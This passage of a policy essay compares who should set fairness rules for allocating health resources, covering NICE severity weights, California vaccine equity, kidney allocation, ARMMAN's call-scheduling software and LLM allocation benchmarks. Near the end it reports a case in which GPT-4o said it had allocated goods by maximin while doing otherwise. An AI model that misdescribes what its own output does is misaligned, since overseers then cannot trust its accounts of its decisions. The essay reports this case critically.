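Since April 2026, NICE has normally accepted new medicines that cost up to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A drug at £50,000 per QALY would be too expensive for a mild illness. If the illness is severe enough for a weight of 1.7, the cost falls to about £29,400 per weighted QALY, and the drug can be accepted. For some very rare diseases, NICE instead gives extra weight to large benefits, up to a factor of 3 for a treatment that adds 30 QALYs or more. This weight depends on the size of the gain regardless of how healthy the patients are, so it isn't a form of priority for the worse off.

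Norway and the Netherlands favour more severe conditions by raising the amount they are willing to pay per QALY, rather than weighting the QALYs themselves. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024) describes both systems as they stood in 2024. Norway measures severity by absolute shortfall. A government committee proposed six classes of severity, with a limit that rises from 275,000 to 825,000 kroner per QALY (about £19,300 to £58,000), and the health service has applied the idea informally. In the Netherlands, the national health care institute uses proportional shortfall. It pays up to €20,000 per QALY for a shortfall of 11% to 40%, €50,000 for 41% to 70% and €80,000 above that. In principle, it does not consider treatments for conditions with a shortfall below 10%.

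Which patient counts as worse off can depend on which of these measures is used. For example, a hypothetical 70-year-old might have a disease that will soon be fatal, while a 10-year-old has one that will shorten and burden a long life.

| | Patient aged 70 | Patient aged 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Future QALYs without the disease | 8 | 24 |
| Future QALYs with current care | 0.3 | 14 |
| Absolute shortfall | 7.7 | 10 |
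| Proportional shortfall | 96% | 42% |
| England | Weight of 1.7 | Weight of 1 |
| Netherlands | Up to €80,000 per QALY | Up to €50,000 per QALY |
| Norway | Lower priority | Higher priority |

None of the three systems directly counts the 60 extra years that the older patient has already lived. A prioritarian who cares about whole lives, as Adler does, would put the child first. None of the systems includes income either, so a rich patient with advanced cancer counts as worse off than a poor one with arthritis. "Priority for the worse off" can therefore mean opposite policies, and whoever defines the term makes much of the decision before anyone discusses weights.

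### Where England's numbers came from

NICE chose the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 so that switching to severity would cost nothing overall, and did not derive them from a survey or a theory of justice. Before 2022, it gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that extended life by at least three months for patients with less than two years to live. A review of its methods found little evidence that the public values such treatments more than others, and better evidence that people favor the severely ill in general. NICE then switched to severity. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues report in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that analysts calculated the shortfalls in 364 past decisions and chose the cut-offs and weights so that the average weight per decision stayed the same as under the old rule.

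By that standard, the rule has worked. The average weight was 1.119 in the decisions used to design it and 1.125 in the first 91 decisions made under it. The drug industry had complained that NICE was using the weights less often than promised, but Wailoo and colleagues found no sign of this. Their evidence is good because they had access to confidential files, although NICE funded the work and employed four of the six researchers. Cost neutrality fixes only the total extra weight, however. Many other combinations of weights and cut-offs would have cost the same and helped different patients.

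The cut-offs help some patients and disadvantage others. In the past decisions that Wailoo and colleagues examined, absolute shortfall exceeded 18 only for patients under 20. Most treatments that had qualified under the old rule would still get extra weight, but usually 1.2 instead of 1.7. A small difference in shortfall can also decide whether a treatment gets extra weight. One lung cancer treatment that would probably have qualified under the old rule got none because its patients' proportional shortfall was just under 85%.

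Hayes and colleagues asked 990 people in England and Wales when a condition becomes severe. Respondents considered a proportional shortfall of about 50% severe and one of about 65% very severe, far below NICE's cut-offs of 85% and 95%. The value they placed on treating sicker patients leveled off at around 1.7 times the value of treating a mild condition. On this evidence, NICE's highest weight is about right but applies to too few people. The drug industry's trade association, whose members would profit from lower cut-offs, paid for the study, which is a reason to repeat it with other funding.

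In 2025, NICE commissioned a public dialogue that brought together 30 people for four workshops totaling 10 hours. According to the final report, *Public dialogue on valuing health gains from treating severe conditions* (2025), participants supported extra weight for severe illness but found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary. Some asked why NICE did not use a sliding scale. They also worried that companies would set prices to take advantage of the higher weights.

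They changed their minds most when they learned that the NHS gets no extra money when NICE approves a drug, so other patients lose care. Many then wanted NICE to use the severity weights only rarely, for highly effective treatments. They were surprised that NICE doesn't know which patients lose out. A survey or consultation that mentions only the people who gain will probably produce higher weights than one that also describes those who lose.

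The dialogue and the earlier survey also produced opposite results on poverty. In Robson and colleagues' survey, the median respondent would count a gain to the poorest fifth seven times as much as one to the richest fifth. In the dialogue, most participants opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups because they thought the NHS should treat people equally whatever their background. But a few younger participants from ethnic minorities, who might gain from the extra weight, strongly supported it. The results may differ partly because survey respondents considered gaps in life expectancy, while dialogue participants considered individual patients and treatments. With only 30 participants, the dialogue can't show how common either view is.

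NICE and the health department have since commissioned a larger study of public preferences. NICE expects the final report by the end of 2027, almost six years after the weights came into use. It isn't obvious who is responsible for the weights. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked the government about the health department's requirement that the severity weights be cost-neutral. Ahmed (2026), in *Medical Treatments*, replied for the department that NICE is responsible for its own methods. But the government announced the higher price limits in December 2025, so a patient who objects to the result could reasonably write to either NICE or the government and be referred to the other.

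### Vaccines in California

In a shortage, a public body may set the share for disadvantaged people directly, without a welfare formula, as California did with COVID-19 vaccines. Kwan, Vargo and colleagues (2025), in *The integration of health equity into policy to reduce disparities*, describe how the state ranked neighborhoods with the Healthy Places Index, which combines 25 measures of local conditions such as income, education, housing and clean air. From March 2021, the quarter of the population living in the least advantaged areas received 40% of the doses, and each of the other quarters received 20%.

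The state health department chose this index for several reasons. Its developers had weighted the 25 measures so that the score tracked life expectancy as closely as possible, whereas many other indices weight their measures equally. Local health departments had helped to develop it and were already using it. It also left out race, which California law bars the state from using in such policies.

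The state also gave local officials a reason to care about the result. From October 2020, large counties could reopen more businesses only if the rate of positive tests was low enough both countywide and in their least advantaged neighborhoods. The state later relaxed its reopening limits once clinics had given two million vaccine doses in the least advantaged quarter of neighborhoods, and again at four million.

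An evaluation that Kwan and colleagues cite estimated that the vaccine policy prevented 160,892 cases, 10,248 hospitalizations and 679 deaths in the least advantaged quarter over eight months. The two research teams overlap, and the figures cover only the people who got the extra doses. Because supply was fixed, everyone else got fewer doses, so the net effect on the state could be larger or smaller. It may well have been positive, since the death rate in the least advantaged quarter was about five times that in the most advantaged in June 2020. For the same reason, a utilitarian might also have sent more doses there. Gaps in vaccination remained in October 2021, when PPIC's *Improving COVID Vaccine Equity in California* (2021) reported lower rates in mostly Latino neighborhoods and among people enrolled in Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes.

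Srivastava, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, counted 37 states that were using some index of disadvantage, of varying design, by the end of March 2021. *Vaccination as an Equaliser?* adds that states used the indices for different purposes. Some reserved a percentage of doses for disadvantaged areas, while others adjusted the allocation by a score or used the index to distribute appointments. Two people in equally poor neighborhoods could therefore have quite different chances of an early dose if they lived in different states.

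### Accountability for reasonableness

If neither theory nor surveys can settle the weights, a fair way of deciding may be the best available substitute. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the best-known account of one in the 1990s. They were writing about American health insurers, private organizations that refuse to pay for some treatments and need to explain why patients should accept this. Daniels had earlier listed unsolved problems in rationing, one of which was how much priority to give to the sickest patients. People who have thought carefully about it still disagree, so he and Sabin asked what a decision maker owes to those who lose. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

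- **Publicity.** The decision maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevant reasons.** Those reasons appeal to evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting different needs with limited money.
- **Appeal and revision.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision maker changes it if better arguments or evidence come up.
- **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the decision maker meets the first three conditions.

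NICE meets these conditions quite well when it judges a single drug. Its committees publish their reasoning, consult on draft recommendations and explain how they handled the comments. NICE also allows a period for appeals. Once it recommends a treatment, the NHS normally has three months to fund it. The severity weights meet the second condition less well. Keeping the budget constant is a relevant reason for limiting the total amount of extra weight, but it doesn't justify starting at 85% instead of 50%, as participants in the dialogue noticed.

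Critics have asked how a procedure can make a decision fair if nobody has said what a fair result would be. Utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of leximin can all give reasons that fair-minded people recognize as relevant, so a committee could adopt any value of γ from 0 upward and still meet the procedure's conditions. Daniels and Sabin would say that the procedure is meant for cases where reasonable people disagree. But the result will then depend on who sits on the committee. If its members resemble the majority in NICE's dialogue, a minority with good arguments for extra weight may lose repeatedly, even if the committee fully explains each decision.

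It is also unclear who decides which people are fair-minded and which reasons are relevant. If the organization itself decides, it can set aside awkward objections before discussion begins. Publicity only partly solves this, because an organization can decide for one reason and publish another.

The right to appeal mainly helps people who know they have lost something and have the means to complain. Drug companies and patient charities have criticized the severity weights in detail. Patients who lose other care because the money goes to a new drug rarely find out, and NICE couldn't tell them. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of changes in how the agency works, points out that the usual limit on cost per QALY exists partly to protect these patients, since nothing else does. An AI allocator could do better because it ranks named people, so its operator can see who would have received a call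 under another rule and ask them what they think.

### Five tests for whoever chooses

The four conditions apply to any decision maker, whether a hospital, a software company or a ministry, so they do little to settle which of these should decide. The public health cases suggest five tests for comparing these decision makers.

Legitimacy comes first because reasonable people disagree about the rule. A body is legitimate if the people affected, or their elected representatives, have given it the task and can take it away. NICE works under an act of Parliament, a stronger mandate than most allocators have. But the exchange over cost neutrality shows that a legal mandate isn't enough. People also need to know which body made a particular choice so that they can hold it to account.

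The second test is local knowledge, because a body can have a mandate without knowing how its rule will work in practice. In the screening example, the answer depended on how many people in each area return a kit and on who pays when money is moved. Someone can choose γ without knowing either. The party that sets the rule should know what the resource does for different groups, or be able to find out, and should know who is missing from the data. California's index was easier to defend because local health departments had worked on it.

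The third test is conflict of interest, meaning whether the party gains money, convenience or reputation from a particular answer. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*, a study by a consultancy, found 41 appraisals in which a company claimed extra severity weight for its own product. In 15 of them, the independent assessors disagreed at least in part. NICE lets companies argue for extra weight but doesn't let them decide. Public bodies have interests too, such as staying within budget and reporting that their own rules work. California's reopening conditions changed the counties' interests instead, since neglecting poor neighborhoods would have kept a county's businesses closed.

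The fourth test is consistency between sites. Similar people should have similar chances wherever they live, unless a difference between places justifies treating them differently. State vaccine rules fail this test where states chose different indices for no particular reason. Using the same index everywhere would not be enough, because one state might reserve 40% of doses for the poorest areas and another 10%. An allocator's rule is uniform only if every site uses the same γ, the same zero point and the same definition of the worse off.

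The fifth is openness to challenge, which covers most of what Daniels and Sabin asked for. Outsiders must be able to see the rule and the reasons for it, object to either, and get a change if they are right. The time this takes matters, because a study that reports in 2027 can improve the weights for future patients but comes too late for many of those whose treatments NICE has assessed since 2022. An operator can change γ in an afternoon, which makes it easy both to correct mistakes and to make changes that nobody notices.

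Hardly any party will do well on all five. A national body can make a rule consistent but may know little about a particular clinic, while the clinic's staff know their patients but may have their own reasons to prefer an easy caseload. California split the decision between the state, which fixed the index and the 40% share, and the counties, which each wrote a plan for spending money in their hardest-hit neighborhoods.

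## If operators choose the rule

The best argument for letting operators choose is that they know the people they serve and have to answer for the results. ARMMAN's staff noticed that SAHELI was sending many calls to mothers at low risk, which the total number of listeners could not show. Priorities also change. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* that health programs need to adjust when they enter a new region or their population shifts, while most planners like SAHELI pursue one fixed objective. An operator that can change the rule doesn't have to wait for a designer to rebuild the software.

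### Local justice

The social theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions such as transplant bodies and draft boards share out scarce goods and burdens, and in 1992 he called their principles "local justice". Unlike utilitarianism and Rawls's theory, which are meant to cover a whole society, local justice concerns one institution and one good, and a principle that suits a hospital may not suit a school. Elster's catalog of principles includes lotteries, queues and quotas. Das (2022) applies the idea to AI in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, and picks out three principles that need a measure of each person's welfare, because software can do the most with those. Each of the three leads to a different choice among the three mothers in the earlier example.

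| Principle | Das's example | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need before the allocation | Homeless services in most of the US | Chitra, who starts at 5% |
| Best position afterward | Selective public schools | Bina, who would reach 80% |
| Greatest gain | Battlefield triage | Asha, who would gain 50 points |

When each person can get only one kind of help, the greatest-gain principle matches the utilitarian rule. The greatest-need principle resembles maximin but does not account for how much the resource would help. If a call could not help Chitra at all, she would still get it under the greatest-need principle, but Asha would get it under leximin.

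Das also explains why an institution might put need first. Transplant lists often favor the sickest patients, even though treating people earlier might produce better results overall. The reason is that when a society passes over its sickest members, everyone feels that it could abandon them too. In a short emergency, people seem more willing to give priority to those who would benefit most. An operator is well placed to judge which of these situations its program resembles.

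But a principle isn't fair just because it has a long history. Elster's catalog also includes power and influence, as when universities favor the children of graduates. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided who would get dialysis, and Das quotes a later verdict that the committee relied on judgments of social worth "heavily weighted toward economic status". Local decision makers can bring prejudices as well as local knowledge. Das also warns that a series of locally just decisions can together create a problem for one group. For example, if the clinic, the school and the housing office all rank people by greatest gain, someone like Chitra may lose out at all three.

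### A menu of rules for health workers

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called the Social Choice Language Model, which would let health workers pick the rule. A worker types a request in plain words, such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries", and the system processes it in four steps.

1. A language model writes reward functions, which are single lines of code that set how much a week of listening counts for each kind of mother. It writes four per round for five rounds, which makes 20 candidates.
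2. A simulator works out the calls that each candidate would lead to, using the Whittle index, and estimates which mothers would end up listening. After each round, the language model picks the candidate that best fits the request and uses it as a starting point for the next round.
3. A scorer gives every candidate a separate score for each part of the request.
4. The rule that the worker has chosen combines these scores, and the candidate with the best result sets the call list.

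The first step matters because plain words are ambiguous. Let s be 1 if a mother is listening, A be 1 if her income is low and B be 1 if she is older. The language model could reasonably translate the "and" in the request as s·A·B or as s·A + s·B. The first function counts listening only by mothers who are both poor and older. The second counts a poor young mother who listens once and a poor older mother who listens twice.

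In the main version of the third step, the language model writes another reward function for each part of the request on its own. The score for part i is the percentage change in that reward compared with the default policy, which treats every mother's listening equally:

score_i = (V_i(candidate) − V_i(default)) / V_i(default)

V_i is the total reward for part i in the simulation. In a version that needs less computation, the language model rates each candidate's fit from 1 to 5.

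The menu offers a "utilitarian" rule, which takes the highest sum of scores, a "Nash" rule, which takes the highest product, and an "egalitarian" rule, which takes the highest minimum. With these invented scores, each rule selects a different candidate:

| Candidate | Low income | Older | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30% | +2% | **32** | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | +18% | +8% | 26 | **144** | 8 |
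| 3 | +11% | +10% | 21 | 110 | **10** |

Simulator scores contain errors, so Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. If every score lies between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen candidate falls short of the best one by at most 1 − α². For α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. The proof assumes positive scores, but a percentage change can be negative. Unless the software guards against this, the Nash rule can score two losses of 10% the same as two gains of 10%, because their products are equal.

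### What the simulations found

The tests used anonymized records from ARMMAN's program, which included each mother's age, income and education. The researchers used past listening to estimate the chance that a mother would engage without a call. Too few mothers had received calls to estimate the effect of calling, so the researchers generated those effects artificially and made them depend on the three traits in different ways. Each simulation covered 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week.

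The researchers wrote 12 requests covering every pair of traits, each giving priority to high or low values of both traits, such as low income and high age. They ran each request on 15 simulated populations, for a total of 180 runs, and compared the system with three methods that relied on a language model alone. The first asked the model once for a reward function. The second was Behari and colleagues' Decision-Language Model, in which the language model writes candidate reward functions and chooses among them. The third added guidance on how to choose. The table shows the average change in listening for the two groups given priority in each request.

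| Method | Sum of the two changes | Smaller of the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, asked once | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Language model writes and chooses | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| The same, with guidance | +4.3% | −5.0% |
| New system, utilitarian | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| New system, Nash | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| New system, egalitarian | +11.5% | +2.1% |

Taking the final choice away from the language model clearly helped. When the model chose alone, one of the two groups the operator wanted to help typically ended up worse off than if the operator had asked for nothing. The results are weaker when the language model also does the scoring. Verma and colleagues write that this version still beats all three alternatives, but their detailed figures include exceptions, such as the Nash rule, where the sum of the changes was −0.7%.

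The egalitarian result should worry anyone who picks that rule to help the group that gains least. The rule gave up almost half of the combined gain, and the smaller change was no better than under the utilitarian rule. This may be partly because the scorer and the test defined the groups differently. The test counted only the most extreme category, such as the lowest income bracket, while the scorer used whatever definition the language model had written. When the researchers counted two categories instead of one, the smaller change was +0.3% under the egalitarian rule, compared with −1.2% under the utilitarian rule. With three categories, it was negative under both rules, at −2.0% and −4.4%. Whether the system fulfilled a request for "low income" therefore depended on a cut-off that wasn't specified in the request.

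Operators would also have to trust code that most of them can't read. In one example from Verma and colleagues, a language model asked to focus on young mothers wrote a function that rewards listening only by women with feature 7. In the list the model was given, feature 7 is schooling to between sixth and ninth grade, and feature 0 is the youngest age group. Unless this is a misprint, the function ignores age. The simulator could expose such a mistake in a candidate function, but the same language model writes the scorer's functions, and a mistake there would distort every score. The tests used Gemini Pro, an early Google model, and newer models should make fewer such errors.

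### Side effects on groups the request did not name

Because the number of calls is fixed, giving one group priority leaves fewer calls for others. In one example, a request to prioritize low-income mothers reduced listening among highly educated mothers, although the request did not mention education. Verma and colleagues measured these effects for all 12 two-part requests and six single-part ones. They measured unintended shifts by calculating how much listening would have to move between categories, such as age groups, to restore the default pattern.

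| What the operator asks for | Summed gain for named groups | Unintended shift | Loss of total listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority only | 13.1% | 0.316 | 5.4% |
| Priority, with other traits kept stable | 15.4% | 0.099 | Not reported |
| Priority, with high total listening | 8.9% | 0.323 | 3.9% |
| All three | 11.5% | 0.142 | 3.9% |

Adding the protections as further parts of the request worked well, but giving the same extra instruction to the language model alone did not. When the researchers told the model to keep other traits stable, the gain for the named groups disappeared and the shift barely fell.

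However, the operator has to know these protections exist and can use them only for traits in the data. Keeping a trait "stable" also preserves whatever pattern the default policy produced. If that policy already neglected mothers with little schooling, keeping education "stable" would continue the neglect.

### What "egalitarian" means on this menu

The rules an operator can choose from balance the parts of the operator's request rather than the welfare of the mothers. One of the 12 test requests was to prioritize women with high incomes and high education. For that request, the "egalitarian" rule makes sure that neither the rich nor the educated gain too little, but its formula does not include poor mothers with no schooling.

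If a request has only one part, the choice of welfare rule makes no difference, because the sum, product and minimum of a single score are the same number. A worker who types "prioritize low-income mothers" gets the same call list whether they select "egalitarian" or "utilitarian".

Even a request with a part for every income bracket would not produce maximin in the philosophical sense, because the scores measure changes from the default policy and give no extra weight to groups that start at a low level. Percentages also favor small groups, a bias that Killian and colleagues had to correct in their Nash rule. A label such as "balance my requests" would describe the third option better.

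No health workers tested the system. Verma and colleagues state that they did not deploy it in the real world, and they built the test requests from a template. The simulations are good evidence that software can carry out an operator's choice more faithfully than a language model can alone. Whether health workers would understand the menu, or choose well from it, is still unknown.

### Three risks and the replies to them

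An operator who can see the results may choose a winner first and then pick the rule that selects them. In the invented table of candidates, a manager who wants to help low-income mothers can select "utilitarian", get candidate 1 and defend the choice with Harsanyi's arguments. A colleague who prefers candidate 3 can select "egalitarian" and cite Rawls. If neither rule gives the desired list, they can reword the request and try again. Operators need to test rules on real cases before they can judge them, so hiding the results would be a poor remedy. They can instead test the rules on last year's records with the names removed, fix the rule before the next intake and record the reason for any later change. These steps make it hard to favor a particular person, but a manager who always prefers the same kind of recipient can still choose a rule that favors that group.

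Operators may also choose a rule to meet a funder's target. In the simulations, following the operator's priorities reduced total listening by about 5%, so a manager whose funder counts listeners has a reason to drop those priorities, whatever the manager believes about fairness. The funder can fix this by also counting listeners among the poorest mothers. Targets can distort the choices of designers and regulators too, but a health worker usually can't change the target, so if an organization lets its workers choose the rule, the funder may in effect be choosing it.

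If every site chooses, similar people will also get different treatment. Suppose two clinics use the same software and data, but one sets γ at 1 and the other at 2. Asha gets the call at the first clinic and Chitra at the second. Supporters of local justice can reply that a uniform rule would ignore differences between places. This is a good reply if the clinic can name a relevant difference, such as a much higher rate of dangerous pregnancies. If the only difference is the manager's view of justice, Asha has a reasonable complaint against the second clinic.

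### Kidneys that skip the list

American organ allocation shows how operators can change a rule without anyone announcing it. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets national policy under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. For each donated organ, software produces a "match run", a list of patients ranked by urgency, distance and other factors. Regional organ procurement organizations are supposed to offer the organ to patients in that order. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines an allocation as "out of sequence" when it departs from the list in a way OPTN policy doesn't allow.

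*Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes out-of-sequence allocation as a tool for placing organs quickly in exceptional cases, but it has become common. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys went to patients out of sequence in 2024, and that such placements had grown 10 to 17 times since 2020, depending on the category. According to ConsultantLive, this was 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Across all organs, the share was 19%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*.

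The usual defense of skipping patients is that strict adherence to the list wastes organs. A kidney deteriorates outside the body, so if hundreds of patients or their doctors have already refused it, going straight to a hospital that will take it may save it. This would justify leaving the list late, but Yu reports that the median position at which organizations left it fell from 393 to 28. Experienced staff may recognize a hard-to-place kidney early, but it is hard to believe that so many more kidneys became hopeless by the 28th patient. According to ConsultantLive, the study Yu describes, which looked at pairs of kidneys from the same donors, concluded that the stated reasons don't justify how early and how widely organizations now skip patients. Becker's Hospital Review cites another explanation from *The New York Times*, that favoritism and convenience account for part of the growth in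 skipping.

OPTN answers the waste argument by noting that the share of unused organs rose along with out-of-sequence allocation. This is weak evidence on its own, because both figures would also rise if procurement organizations recovered more organs in poor condition, and even more organs might have gone unused without out-of-sequence allocation. The legal answer is stronger. Federal regulations allow a transplant center to redirect an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but the US health department advised OPTN that this exception doesn't cover offers by procurement organizations.

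Oversight was slow partly because the records were poor, and patients can't object to being skipped if they don't know about it. A procurement organization enters a code when it skips a patient, and one of the codes is "Other". The preprint *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* examined transplants from 2021 to 2023 and concluded that unusual codes hid some of the out-of-sequence allocations.

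On February 21, 2025, the health secretary ordered OPTN to prepare plans for clearer policy and better compliance (OPTN, 2025). In May, HRSA asked for a definition of out-of-sequence allocation precise enough to count cases, and a public dashboard followed in August. A sample compliance report from OPTN compares an organization's out-of-sequence rate with the national rate and lists the share of its out-of-sequence organs that went to each hospital, which could help reveal favoritism.

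Early data available by April 2026 showed fewer departures from the rules than in 2025 (OPTN, 2026). OPTN's board heard that closer oversight had already changed behavior, which is plausible, though the fall could have other causes. The reforms keep some room for judgment. OPTN has drafted criteria for identifying kidneys that may need a faster route, so that staff can move them quickly within the rules and auditors can spot the remaining departures more easily. Its board has also discussed physician discretion and routine audits together. This approach is sensible because most of the harm came from exceptions that nobody had defined or counted.

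### Why an operator is not like a passenger

Researchers have had a similar argument about who should decide whether a self-driving car saves its passengers or other people in an unavoidable crash. Each passenger could choose through a personal ethics setting, or the state could impose a mandatory setting on everyone. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argue that personal settings would trap people in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

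*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides, gives an example in which three people travel in two cars, two in one car and one in the other. Each person is equally likely to be in any seat, and the occupants of one car must die. If both cars minimize deaths, only the person traveling alone dies. If both cars protect their own passengers, the number of deaths depends on which car controls the outcome. One death and two deaths are equally likely, so the average is 1.5.

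To see the trap, consider one traveler's risk of death under each combination of settings:

| | Others minimize deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| You minimize deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| You protect yourself | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Choosing a car that protects you lowers your risk whatever other people choose. But if everyone does this, each person's risk is 1/2, compared with 1/3 if everyone chose a car that minimizes deaths. Gogoll and Müller therefore conclude that the government should require all cars to minimize harm.

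*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores letting passengers choose how a self-driving car weighs their lives against other people's. The knob runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. It sets a weight x between 0 and 1 on the passenger's life and 1 − x on another person's, and the car multiplies each weight by that person's risk of death. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving gives the passenger a 50% chance of dying, and going straight gives a pedestrian a 90% chance. The weighted risk is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves.

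Contissa and colleagues defend the knob partly on legal grounds. The law often excuses people who save their own lives at the expense of someone else's, but it may not excuse a programmer who makes that choice for them in advance. The knob would also make self-driving cars more acceptable to people who would refuse to ride in one that might sacrifice them. Contissa and colleagues accept that the knob needs limits. At x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk, and they doubt that this would be legal. They want each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow.

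Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting and would give cars no rule for choosing between lives. An allocator could approximate this with a lottery or a queue, but that can greatly reduce the benefit. In ARMMAN's first trial, calling mothers in order of enrollment prevented far fewer engagement drops than calling them by index.

The legal argument for the knob doesn't apply to operators because, unlike passengers, they don't have their own lives at stake. Contissa and colleagues say that when the passenger is in no danger, the knob should have no effect and the car should minimize deaths. A health worker's life is never at stake in ranking mothers, so the worker has no claim to self-defense. The worker may know the mothers well, though, which is a good reason to listen to the worker.

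The prisoner's dilemma can still arise if operators compete for the same resource. A hospital that accepts kidneys out of sequence helps its own patients, while one that follows the list may lose offers. If enough hospitals and procurement organizations bypass the list, patients can no longer rely on their place in it, even at hospitals that once benefited. ARMMAN's workers don't compete in this way, because calling one mother doesn't reduce the calls another operator can make. Letting operators choose is therefore much riskier for kidneys than for phone calls.

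## If designers choose the rule

Designers can find a fault in a rule before it deprives anyone of a call or a kidney. Killian and colleagues, for example, corrected their Nash rule's bias toward small groups while still running simulations. A clinic that ranks a few dozen people a week might never have noticed the bias. A designer can also install the same rule everywhere, so Asha's chance of a call doesn't depend on which clinic she attends.

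Sometimes designers can't avoid the choice. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) gives three reasons why moral decisions end up in software. A decision may be needed too fast for a person to make it, be too small to bother anyone with, or be part of a calculation that no person could do. Kidney exchanges involve such a calculation. Patients with willing but incompatible donors trade those donors, and software searches for the best set of trades. If two sets help the same number of people, the program still has to return one of them, so whoever wrote it has chosen between patients, perhaps by accident.

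### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The best-known accident of this kind involved software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and the hospital automatically flagged the top 3% for extra care.

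The designers had used cost as a stand-in for need. But at the cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they had received less care. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of patients flagged rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

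This software would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, since it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A higher γ would not have helped either, because the program treated low costs as a sign of good health. The extra priority for the "worse off" would have gone to patients who were already getting the most care.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It and the researchers then tried predicting a mix of health and cost. Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller. In October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary made the software, and told it to stop using the software unless it could show that it did not discriminate. A central designer can correct such a mistake at every site at once. But outsiders found this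 one only because a hospital gave them both the scores and the medical records.

### Language models that hand out work

With a language model, the designer may not write down a rule at all. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested what happens then by making 20 models play the mayor of a small town who hands out paid work. The 12 recipients were smaller language models of very different ability. Each of 63 task sequences contained 50 questions, and if a recipient failed, the mayor could give the question to someone else. Recipients earned a commission for every assignment, whether they succeeded or not. The score was

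(1 − Gini) × (questions solved / cost)

The Gini index here compares how many assignments each recipient got. The cost depends on the length of the recipients' answers and the speed of the model that wrote them. The researchers also tried simple strategies that need no language model.

| Who allocates | Evenness (1 − Gini) | Output per cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | **36.46** |
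| Rule: those with the best output per cost so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two rules that each fit in one line of code beat all 20 models, and choosing at random beat 15 of them. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all from 2025 and since replaced by newer versions.

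Shi and colleagues conclude that most language models have a strong "utilitarian" default, and they repeat this in the version that appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Their data don't support this conclusion well. They count tasks as the recipients' welfare, so a utilitarian mayor would add up the tasks and wouldn't mind who got them. Such a mayor might even prefer incompetent recipients, because each failure creates another paid assignment. Output per cost instead measures value for whoever wants the questions answered. It is also a ratio rather than a total, so solving 40 questions at a cost of 1 beats solving 50 at a cost of 2.

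The models weren't good at maximizing output per cost. The most efficient, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, reached 69.46, little more than half the simple rule's score. Grok 4 shared out work less evenly than random choice did and was hardly more efficient. Shi and colleagues offer a better explanation. The instructions rated each recipient's ability, and several models kept following these ratings after the results had shown them to be a poor guide. Grok 4's allocations had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings and only 0.26 with actual output per cost. Much of the inequality therefore looks like poor judgment, and a designer who mistook it for a moral preference would try to fix the wrong thing.

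Small changes to the instructions, which already told the mayor to be fair and efficient, shifted the allocations. Adding a threat of penalties for inequality raised evenness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered output per cost by about 6. Claude Sonnet 4 changed most, with evenness up by 0.23 and output per cost down by about 18. Describing fairness as a value in itself raised evenness by only 0.02. A business could change who gets the work by adding one sentence to the instructions, without recording it as a change of policy.

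A designer also cannot assume that a model follows the rule stated in its output. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces an answer in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, divided four goods among three people and described the result as max-min fair (maximin). Once each person had one good, their totals were 47, 48 and 20. The model then gave the last good to the first person, who had 47, rather than to the third, who had 20.

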